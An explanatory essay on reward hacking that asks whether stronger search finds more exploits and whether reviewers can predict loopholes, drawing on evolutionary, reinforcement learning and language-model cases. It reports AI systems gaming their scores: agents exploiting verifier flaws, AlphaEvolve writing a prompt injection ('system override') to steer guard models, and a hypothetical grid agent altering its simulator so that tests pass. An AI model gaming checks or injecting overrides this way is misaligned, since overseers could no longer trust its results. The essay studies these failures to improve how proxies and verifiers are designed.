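# Do stronger optimizers find more loopholes, and can reviewers foresee them?

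## What stronger search and unintended solutions mean

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It can arise wherever a search process optimizes a number that only approximates what someone wants. The process may be an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the candidates that score best, or reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. People do it too. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings. Goodhart's law describes the general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

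Designers of such scores want to know whether a stronger search makes unintended solutions more likely, and whether a person, or a tool they use, can find the loopholes before the search begins. Each question combines quantities that can move in opposite directions.

### A robot, a camera and a rug

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a household robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner wants all three rooms clean. That is the intended task, meaning what the designer wants done, whether or not the score captures it. To extend their example, suppose the owner is out all day, so a camera photographs the attic floor and a program gives the robot one point whenever the photograph shows a clean floor. The point is the proxy, the measurable score that stands in for the intended task. The program is the verifier, which decides whether a submission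 gets the reward. For an AI system that writes code, the verifier is usually a test suite. The house, camera and scoring program make up the environment, meaning the task, tools and scoring in which an agent trains or takes a test. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action. In current systems, that rule is usually a neural network.

The score in this arrangement doesn't depend on the bedroom or the kitchen, and a photograph cannot show dirt under a rug. Each of these gaps is a loophole, a difference between the proxy and the intended task that allows a high score while the task stays undone. An exploit is a particular solution that uses a loophole, such as dragging the rug over the dirt. One loophole can allow many exploits, since a blanket would hide the dirt as well as a rug. Reward hacking doesn't require intent. A robot that knocks the rug into place by accident,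 and repeats the motion because it raised its score, is reward hacking just as much as a robot that planned it.

Suppose the owner comes home and finds the attic actually clean. This is weaker evidence that the scoring is sound than it seems. The scoring may have no loophole, or it may have one that the robot never found because it had only tried vacuuming motions. Or the robot may have been able to move the rug, but something in its training steered it away from doing so.

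Whether a loophole exists depends on the proxy and the environment. Whether an optimizer can find it depends on search strength, which is how much of the space of possible solutions the optimizer can effectively reach. Search strength increases with more tries, more training, a more capable model (such as a reinforcement learning agent with a larger network) or more information about the scoring. Propensity is whether the system then uses what it can find. Experimenters can partly separate these three factors by ordering a system to cheat and measuring the share of attempts that succeed. This attack success rate gives information about whether loopholes exist and whether the system can find them, but almost no information about propensity. The hacking rate in an ordinary run depends on all three factors, so a newer model that hacks less often than its predecessor may still be better at finding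 loopholes but have a lower propensity to use them.

### A toy model of search

Some arithmetic shows why "stronger search finds more exploits" and "stronger search produces more exploits" are different claims. The numbers in this model are made up for illustration.

In best-of-n selection, which developers use with language models, an optimizer generates n candidate solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that an exploit outscores every honest solution and that each candidate has a 0.001 chance of being an exploit. The winner is then an exploit whenever at least one turns up, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n. That is about 10% at n = 100, 63% at n = 1,000, and close to 100% at n = 10,000. The probability rises only because there are more candidates, since each one is still equally likely to be an exploit.

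This result depends heavily on the exploit scoring above every honest solution. Suppose instead that one candidate in a hundred is an excellent honest solution that scores higher than the exploit. The winner is now an exploit only if the search finds an exploit and no excellent solution. The chance of this rises from about 1% at n = 10 to 3.5% at n = 100, then falls below one in ten thousand at n = 1,000, because a search that large almost always finds an excellent solution. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which sorts a proxy's errors by their effects, makes the same distinction, saying that maximizing the proxy can lead to reward hacking when a bad output scores above the best one. It adds that in gradual training, unlike in best-of-n, a bad output with a middling proxy score can stall the policy nearby and slow real improvement, even though the best output still scores higher.

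Many verifiers only pass or fail submissions rather than ranking them. Let h be the probability that a submission passes honestly and e the probability that it passes through an exploit. Exploits then make up a share e/(h + e) of the passes.

| Case | h | e | Exploits among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker searcher, ordinary task | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Stronger searcher, same task | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% |
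| Very hard task | 0.001 | 0.01 | 91% |

The stronger searcher finds exploits five times as often, but they make up a smaller share of its accepted solutions because its rate of legitimate solutions increases by an even larger factor. Two people comparing the same systems could therefore correctly report opposite trends if one measured exploits per attempt and the other measured exploits per accepted solution. On the very hard task, almost every solution the verifier accepts is an exploit.

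Retrying until something passes changes the share of passes that are exploits across a mixture of tasks, though not on a single task. Suppose one task has the stronger searcher's figures and another has those of the very hard task. With a single try at each, about 6% of the passes are exploits, since the hard task hardly ever produces a pass. With a thousand tries at each, both tasks end in a pass and the expected share rises to 48%. Almost all the extra tries go to the hard task, where an honest pass is less likely.

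Measurements support this picture, though they come from models that are now old. For *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each of several language models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with short test suites. They then ran the solutions that passed through a much longer suite. A larger share of the weaker models' passing solutions turned out to be wrong, and for some of these models even unlimited retries could not reach the accuracy that GPT-4o, a strong model of the time, had on its first attempt. Problems that took more attempts also tended to be harder and more prone to false passes. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. These false passes look more like ordinary bugs that the tests missed than like attempts to cheat, so the study provides evidence about h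 and e but hardly any about propensity. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Solutions that passed an automatic check but failed manual grading were more common on harder benchmarks, and drawing more samples did not close the gap.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

The toy model assumes that a loophole exists. Skalse and colleagues asked when that assumption holds. J1(π) is the average true reward that a policy π earns, and J2(π) is its average proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′). Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

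In the house example, suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, although the owner values them at 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only either clean a room or leave it. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, more policies are available, and the same proxy becomes hackable. For example, always cleaning only the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine days in ten gives an average proxy reward of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9.

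The theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable on the set of all policies, including randomised ones, then either one of them is constant or they rank every policy in the same order. So no useful proxy can simplify the true reward and still be unhackable. The same is true when the set includes only policies that come close to the best possible reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

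The argument is short for policies that can remember the past, but policies without memory need a harder proof. A policy with memory can flip a biased coin at the start to choose between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. As the bias, meaning the probability of choosing the best policy, goes from 0 to 1, both average rewards rise from their lowest value to their highest. Any other policy π matches this mixture in true reward at some bias α and in proxy reward at some bias β. If α and β differ, a mixture with a bias halfway between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the pair is unhackable, α must therefore equal β for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies the same way.

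For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in that result and supplied the missing condition, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. It also reached the main impossibility theorem by a separate route, so that theorem looks solid.

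A "hackable" proxy is less worrying for a designer than the word suggests, because a proxy qualifies if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, however small the difference and however unlikely a search is to find them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which the robot is unlikely to stumble on. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem nearly settles whether loopholes exist, at least for rich sets of policies, but not whether an optimizer will find and use them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under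 some reference policy, and is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A coding task is called hackable once someone has shown that its verifier accepts an exploit.

### When a capable agent does harm

A single wrong score in a proxy can be enough to cause disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes the trains collide. The proxy matches the first three values but gives the collision 1.0. One optimizer in the paper starts from equal odds and weights each setting by e^(k × proxy score), where k is optimizing power. The expected human value is 0.5 at k = 0, 0.26 at k = 10 and under 0.0001 at k = 100. Cross and colleagues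 prove that, if the world is continuous, a proxy this bad exists however tightly designers limit its disagreement with human values. They note that this doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, get closer to the question of likelihood by asking how much information a safe proxy has to carry. In their model a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome and conveys some information about it, from which a proxy results. The agent then learns exactly how the environment responds to each policy and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Let T be the level of true reward below which they speak of catastrophe. Let U be, roughly, what the agent would achieve by maximizing a reward that had nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Let a be the attainability of the most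 attainable outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about. If the agent's expected true reward is to reach T, then

bits of information in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × D(T, U),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are, which here grows without limit as U approaches zero. The intuition is that pointing to a good outcome takes information, and that any particular good outcome is probably out of reach. The designer therefore needs a long list of fallbacks, about 1/a of them.

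With T = 0.5, U = 0.001 and a = one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The bound becomes prohibitive only for much more extreme values, which Marklund and colleagues think real tasks have. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome would take terabytes and that the list would contain millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities.

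The result also needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment and never updates it. Reward must depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and what the designer wants must be independent of what is attainable. The agent must also fully maximize, whereas developers usually stop training early and freeze the network. The hardest assumption to accept is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning that one flooded kitchen is bad would not help predict whether the next one is. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that have equal reward. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole group is, and the paper argues that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, which keeps the requirement enormous. If large groups nearly always contain something attainable,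 the factor 1/a shrinks towards 1 and the result becomes much weaker.

The paper's companion theorem, Goldilocks' law, concerns an agent that a penalty keeps close to the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. However few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and constraint strength lets the agent beat those uninformed policies, provided that some of them are at least sometimes better than others. Limited search with a poor proxy can therefore be useful even when unlimited search with the same proxy can be disastrous. The theorem does not specify how to find the right constraint or how large the gain will be.

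The definition of catastrophe has since changed. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a definition based on maximizing an unrelated reward problematic, because it depends on what such an agent would actually achieve. They now measure performance on a scale between the value with no agent deployed and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They also note that knowing a proxy can be hacked is not enough to tell whether the resulting policy helps or harms.

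### Scoring a prediction of loopholes

The March paper on catastrophe describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who had thought of this could have ruled it out, but according to Marklund and colleagues, there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Experimenters can measure how far short a list falls.

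A design review is any check of a proxy or environment for loopholes before optimization starts, whether by people or AI attackers. Suppose a review of the cleaning robot's score lists eight suspected loopholes. After a year of training and deliberate attacks, the owner knows of ten real ones, four of which were on the list. Coverage is the share of the loopholes eventually found that the review had identified, here 4/10, or 40%. Precision is the share of predicted loopholes that were real, here 4/8, or 50%. The owner repairs the four. Attackers who had fooled the verifier in 60 of 100 attempts now fool it in 45, so attack success after repair is 45%.

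All of these figures can look better than they should. Coverage depends on how hard anyone searched after the review. If a stronger robot finds ten more loopholes, coverage drops to 20% although the review is the same, and a weak optimizer makes any review look good. A reviewer who names only the rug has perfect precision but 10% coverage. One who writes "the camera might be fooled" can claim to have predicted almost anything, so predictions must be specific enough to test and written down before the run. Attack success depends on the attackers, and a verifier can bring it to zero by rejecting every submission, so it means little without the rate at which honest work passes.

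Even if 40% of loopholes really are found and repaired, the share of passes that are exploits may fall very little. On the toy model's very hard task, with h = 0.001, suppose ten equally common loopholes together produce the exploit rate of 0.01. Repairing four of them lowers e to 0.006 and reduces the share of passes that are exploits from 91% to 86%.

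## Evolved creatures, circuits and programs

Many of the best-known exploits come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms start with a population of candidate solutions, often random, and score each one with a fitness function, which is the proxy. They select the better candidates as parents and make offspring by copying them with random changes or by combining two parents. They then score the offspring and repeat the cycle, sometimes for thousands of generations. A larger population or more generations makes the search stronger.

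*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of searches that surprised the people running them. For each exploit, we can ask whether a reviewer could have found the loophole from the fitness function alone, or only by knowing the simulator or hardware. We would be answering in hindsight, though, and Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable a known result was.

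### Loopholes in the score itself

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the neural networks that moved their joints. Each land creature was scored on its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. Falling converted a tall body's potential energy into speed. Sims closed the loophole by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began. A reviewer who knew the scoring rule and that bodies could take almost any shape could have foreseen the exploit, because falling can raise a ten-second average just as walking can. Sims's web page on the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating", so at least some of the exploits surprised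 him.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, which a tower can't raise by standing still. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. This case is more informative about foresight than Sims's, because Krcah already knew that tall bodies were the problem and had redesigned the score to deal with them, yet the new score still allowed a second exploit that depended on height.

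GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. For one faulty sorting program, the researchers' tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Anyone who considered an empty list while reading the tests could have seen the gap. In another project, the score limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

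A third GenProg case would have been harder to predict. The scoring program compared each candidate program's output with target answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to it and all the other candidates. The researchers noticed the sudden increase in perfect scores, inspected the programs and found them still broken. To foresee this, a reviewer would have had to know that candidates could delete files and how the scoring program handled a missing file.

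### Loopholes in simulators and hardware

Other exploits depend on flaws in the simulator, which a reviewer could not find by reading the fitness function. When Sims evolved swimmers, his simulator calculated motion with a simple method whose errors grew when body parts moved fast. Creatures that rapidly twitched small parts gained energy from those errors and sped through the water. Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced very small robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes moved the robot along. To foresee this, a reviewer would have needed to know both how the simulator set its time step and how it handled contact with the ground.

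In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Some candidates applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and was recorded as zero, which counted as zero stress and earned a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately on a problem he had expected to take many generations. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The exploit took very little search to find, but a reviewer would have had to check the range of the simulator's numbers to predict it.

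Even people who know a system well can miss such bugs. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The algorithm found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing to the next level but kept awarding points. The score reached nearly a million, against a previous best of around 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug, even though people had played the game for decades.

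The most famous hardware case is harder to classify. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire. He evolved a circuit of up to 100 cells that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock, testing every candidate on the real chip. With a population of 50, the search took 5,000 generations over two to three weeks, and the final circuit appeared to work perfectly. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Some cells with no connected path to the output were necessary, presumably because they affected their neighbours through some physical effect outside the normal wiring. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit also worked only at the temperatures in the lab and depended on the quirks of that particular chip.

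Thompson wanted the search to use the physics of the silicon freely, so the odd cells were not in themselves an exploit. There is a loophole only if the intended task includes working on another chip or in a warmer room, which the score did not measure. A reviewer could have predicted from the plan that the circuit might not transfer, but probably not which physical effect would prevent it.

Thompson did deal with a plainer loophole. His score was proportional to

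|k1 × A − k2 × B|,

where A is the total output, summed over time, during five bursts of the 1 kHz tone, and B is the same for 10 kHz. A useless circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time at either frequency, so A and B ought to be equal. But the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and with k1 = k2 = 1 these circuits earned a small score and the search could not get past them. Thompson set the two constants about 0.7% apart, which reduced the score for copying to zero. He chose them by experiment, so he seems to have learned of the problem from measurements rather than by inspecting the formula.

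### What a collection of surprises can prove

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 accounts from 90 submissions solicited through mailing lists, and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts prove that such exploits exist and that competent designers missed them. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the searches that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, and they suggest a survey to measure how often surprises occur. Published papers, by contrast, understate how often exploits occur, because they usually report the final successful experiment and leave out the exploits that researchers fixed along the way.

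The collection is even less useful for measuring coverage, because a loophole that the designer fixed before the main run, like the one in Thompson's formula, rarely becomes an anecdote. Suppose that designers foresaw and repaired 95 of every 100 loopholes. Only the other five could become surprising stories, so the coverage calculated from those stories would be zero, just as it would be if the designers had foreseen only five.

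Some of the surprises were valid solutions, so a reviewer who treated every suspicious success as cheating would sometimes be wrong. One team evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk after damage, and assumed that no solution existed for the case where its feet never touched the ground. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Babak Hodjat's team had a solution to a logic problem, but the solution seemed to contain too few rules to work. They expected to find a bug in the scoring, yet the solution passed every possible case.

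The accounts are more informative about repairs. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. After Ofria made the inputs match the normal environment, organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. His third repair, tracking replication rates along each line of descent, worked. Physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon got a first result that put all the atoms at one point. They patched their energy model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they left the project. These are selected stories too, but in each one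 an expert who had just seen a loophole overlooked the next one.

None of the accounts compares a weaker search with a stronger one on the same task. Feldt's exploit appeared almost at once, while Thompson's circuit evolved for thousands of generations before it worked.

### Running the same search for longer

Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) varied the amount of search in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*. They evolved a controller for a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots that had to gather on one of two black patches in an arena. The score was the share of the robots on the more crowded patch after 240 seconds. In each round, the algorithm tested 100 neural networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20, and filled the other 80 places with mutated copies. The team ran this search 30 times and saved the best network after 4,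 16, 64 and 256 rounds. They tested each saved network once in simulation and once on the real robots.

Between rounds 64 and 256, as the number of simulated trials per search rose from 64,000 to 256,000, average performance improved in simulation, which served as the proxy, but got worse on the real robots. Both changes were statistically significant. Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign and compare it to overfitting, in which a neural network gets better on its training examples and worse on new ones. They suggest stopping the search early, which fits Marklund and colleagues' theorem that limited optimization of a poor proxy can still be useful.

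The comparison with overfitting had led the team to predict this pattern before the experiment. They correctly foresaw that the simulator would mislead a long search, but they didn't predict which of its flaws would be responsible. The paper doesn't identify such a flaw either, and many small mismatches could have produced the decline without anything as distinct as Sims's falling creatures. It also covers only one algorithm and one task, and Birattari and colleagues call the results preliminary. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had a similar result. A simpler type of controller, which restricted what the search could produce, did worse in simulation than a neural network but better on real robots.

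### Language models that propose the candidates

Random mutation uses no knowledge of the task. Newer systems replace it with a language model that reads earlier solutions and writes changed versions. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the new versions with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. They matched the best known result on most of them and improved several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes instead of genuine solutions.

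Some of the loopholes came from verifiers that replaced a condition on infinitely many points with a finite check. For example, a program that checks whether a function is positive at a thousand points will accept one that dips below zero between them. The first problem the team tried was to find how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and calculated the overlaps by numerical integration. It always eventually produced a highly irregular function that caused errors in the integration and received an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value could not exceed 0.411, so a false score above that is easy to recognise.

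Georgiev and colleagues attribute some of this to inexperience. They would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, whose integrals need no such approximation. Someone who knew numerical methods could have predicted the exploit from the scoring code, though not from the mathematical problem. The team took more care with another problem, which asks for the largest sofa that can get round a corner. For the three-dimensional version, they moved the sofa in very small steps and counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor, so the score was a guaranteed lower bound. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another AlphaEvolve paper, lists designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics among the jobs left to the mathematician.

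In another experiment, an exploit overtook an honest solution. The team invented a puzzle in which a player questions three guards, who lie or tell the truth by different rules, and then opens one of three doors. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guaranteed the $110 prize. But cheap language models played the guards and often misunderstood the complicated questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The model then proposed prompt injection, text that overrides another model's instructions, and wrote that it would "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final version told the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully, and it earned the full $110. In the toy model's terms, the best honest solution found scored 94 and the exploit scored 110, so further search favoured the exploit. The flaw was unusual because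 the scoring undervalued a correct answer. Anyone who had first tested the guards with the known solution would have noticed it.

On a different problem, Georgiev and colleagues varied search strength by raising the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20 and comparing a cheap language model with an expensive one. With more threads, the search beat the best known result sooner but at a higher total cost. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one. They didn't report how the rate of cheating changed.

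### Research agents that gamed their scores

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent works on each candidate for up to an hour, writing and running its own code. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each search session produced at most about fifteen candidates per problem, far fewer than the thousands common in AlphaEvolve. The agents still gamed the scores in four incidents, usually within a single round. Two incidents occurred in a search for planets in TESS space telescope data, where a program that Ganesan calls a referee judged each claimed dip in a star's brightness.

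| Task | Flaw in the score | What agents submitted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest neural network that adds two 10-digit numbers | Ignored constants written into the code | A "one-parameter" network with four weights turned into constants | Count constants that act as weights |
| Seven-qubit quantum code | Partial credit for any error below 1 | An unconfirmed larger code with error 0.072, which outscored a confirmed smaller one | Credit only below 0.01 |
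| Planet search, first referee | No physical limits on a dip | Dips of 500–1,200%, sudden steps in brightness and about 90 pairs of eclipsing stars | Physical limits and extra tests |
| Planet search, second referee | No cap on signals seen only once or twice | 240 single dips and 39 pairs of dips | Require three dips and cap the rest |

A careful reader of the scoring rules could probably have found all four flaws. Such a reader could have noticed, for instance, that a star can't lose more than 100% of its light. In the first and last incidents, the agents disclosed the exploit in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. The agents on the addition task listed the loophole when asked about risks for a reviewer, and a planet-hunting agent wrote in its notebook that the uncapped signals offered extra credit. Ganesan describes reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect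 exploits. But it works only after the search has started, so it isn't a design review, and four incidents, two of them with disclosures, are too few to estimate reliably how often agents disclose exploits. Ganesan also didn't systematically check the agents' logs for attempts to read hidden data or escape their sandboxes.

Unlike the collection of anecdotes, the paper reports the total number of runs. Of 104 runs on fourteen problems, 39 beat the score of the solution they started from, and eight of those 39 owed their gain wholly or partly to a flawed score. The exploit rate was therefore 8% per attempt and 21% per accepted solution, counting every apparent improvement as accepted. Neither figure shows whether exploits become more common with stronger search, because Ganesan used a single model for the agents and did not repeat runs under matched conditions.

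Ganesan credits two defences: scores hidden from the agents, and tests of the verifiers on known good and bad cases. The hidden scores can't explain everything, because on tasks without hidden data they come from running the same verifier again, which repeats any error in the scoring rule. The repairs also had a drawback. The final planet referee rejected all 80 random fake claims, but it also rejected 13 of 60 known objects of interest in one set and 19 of 49 known planets in another. Random fakes are also easier to catch than claims from an agent trying to raise its score.

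In three later runs, agents chose the problem and wrote the verifier themselves. Another agent then reviewed each verifier and tried to build invalid solutions that the verifier would accept. The reviewer made 18 to 24 attempts per problem, and all failed. The review did catch an out-of-date record in the first run, which would otherwise have led to a false claim of discovery.

The reviewing agent missed a serious flaw in the second run. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the score range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. Any agent could have earned full marks with a known, inferior network, but none did. The reviewing agent had looked for invalid networks that the verifier would accept, but this flaw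 rewarded valid networks that were worse. It also reported the record's score as 0.545, which would have been correct if the range had been the right way round. Ganesan, who had made the same mistake on a chip-design task, recommends checking in advance that, among known solutions, the better ones receive higher scores.

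## Reinforcement learning agents given larger networks and more training

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates, whereas reinforcement learning usually trains a single policy. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights of the policy's neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This cycle often repeats millions of times. An exploit that the agent finds once by chance can come to dominate its behaviour, because each success makes the agent more likely to use it again.

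OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

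Points for targets are a shaping reward, given for steps towards a goal so that the agent learns faster. As DeepMind (2020) explains, such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, such as distance along the course, so a boat that circles back loses whatever it gained on the way out. A reviewer could have applied this test to CoastRunners before any training, by checking whether a boat can return to where it started with a net gain in points. The post describes only the finished agent, so it doesn't show whether a weaker one would have raced properly.

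### Nine flawed proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of varying capability on each. They then measured the true reward, a formula for the intended task that the agents never received.

In the traffic task, the agent drives some of the cars on a highway, and simulated human drivers control the rest. In the COVID task, it tightens, loosens or maintains social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third task, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. In the fourth, it gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

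Pan and colleagues sort the flaws in proxy rewards into three kinds. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but weights them incorrectly. A proxy with an ontological flaw measures something different to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope flaw measures only part of the area or period that matters.

They measured search strength mainly by the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the agent's network. They varied this number by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

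| Task | Kind of flaw | Proxy | True reward fell in larger networks? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
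| COVID | Misweighting | Health cost too small | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk replaces expected cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped abruptly at some network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

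They also tried three other measures of search strength, each on one task. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy at the expense of the true reward. In traffic, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps, and finer steps lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward tended to fall slightly. But the proxy reward hardly changed in the traffic and COVID experiments, and it should have risen if the more capable agents had found better exploits. Those agents may instead have moved among policies with similar proxy rewards but different true rewards.

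Two of the five harmful cases also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules are unpopular when infections aren't visible, but some public health officials would welcome it. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin. The true reward is based on a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more than it saved, though a richer patient might prefer it for the lower risk.

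### The car that never merges

In the highway merge, a more convincing example, the agent controls the acceleration of cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on a 3 km stretch of highway and the agent's car is on the ramp. If it merges, the others have to slow down for it, and all 21 cars average 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, and the average over all 21 cars is 20 × 30 / 21, or 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, but it can make the average commute longer. Every commute takes 120 seconds if the agent's car merges. If it stops and takes an hour to get through, while the other 20 cars take 100 seconds each, the average commute is (20 × 100 + 3,600)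 / 21, or 267 seconds, more than twice as long.

Total speed can rise while commute times get worse because a car's speed cannot fall below zero. A stationary car lowers the total by only the 25 metres per second it would have contributed, however long it waits, and the other 20 cars make up for that if each gains more than 1.25 metres per second. The stationary car's commute time, however, keeps growing as it waits. A reviewer who asked how the score treats a stationary car could have found the loophole with pencil and paper.

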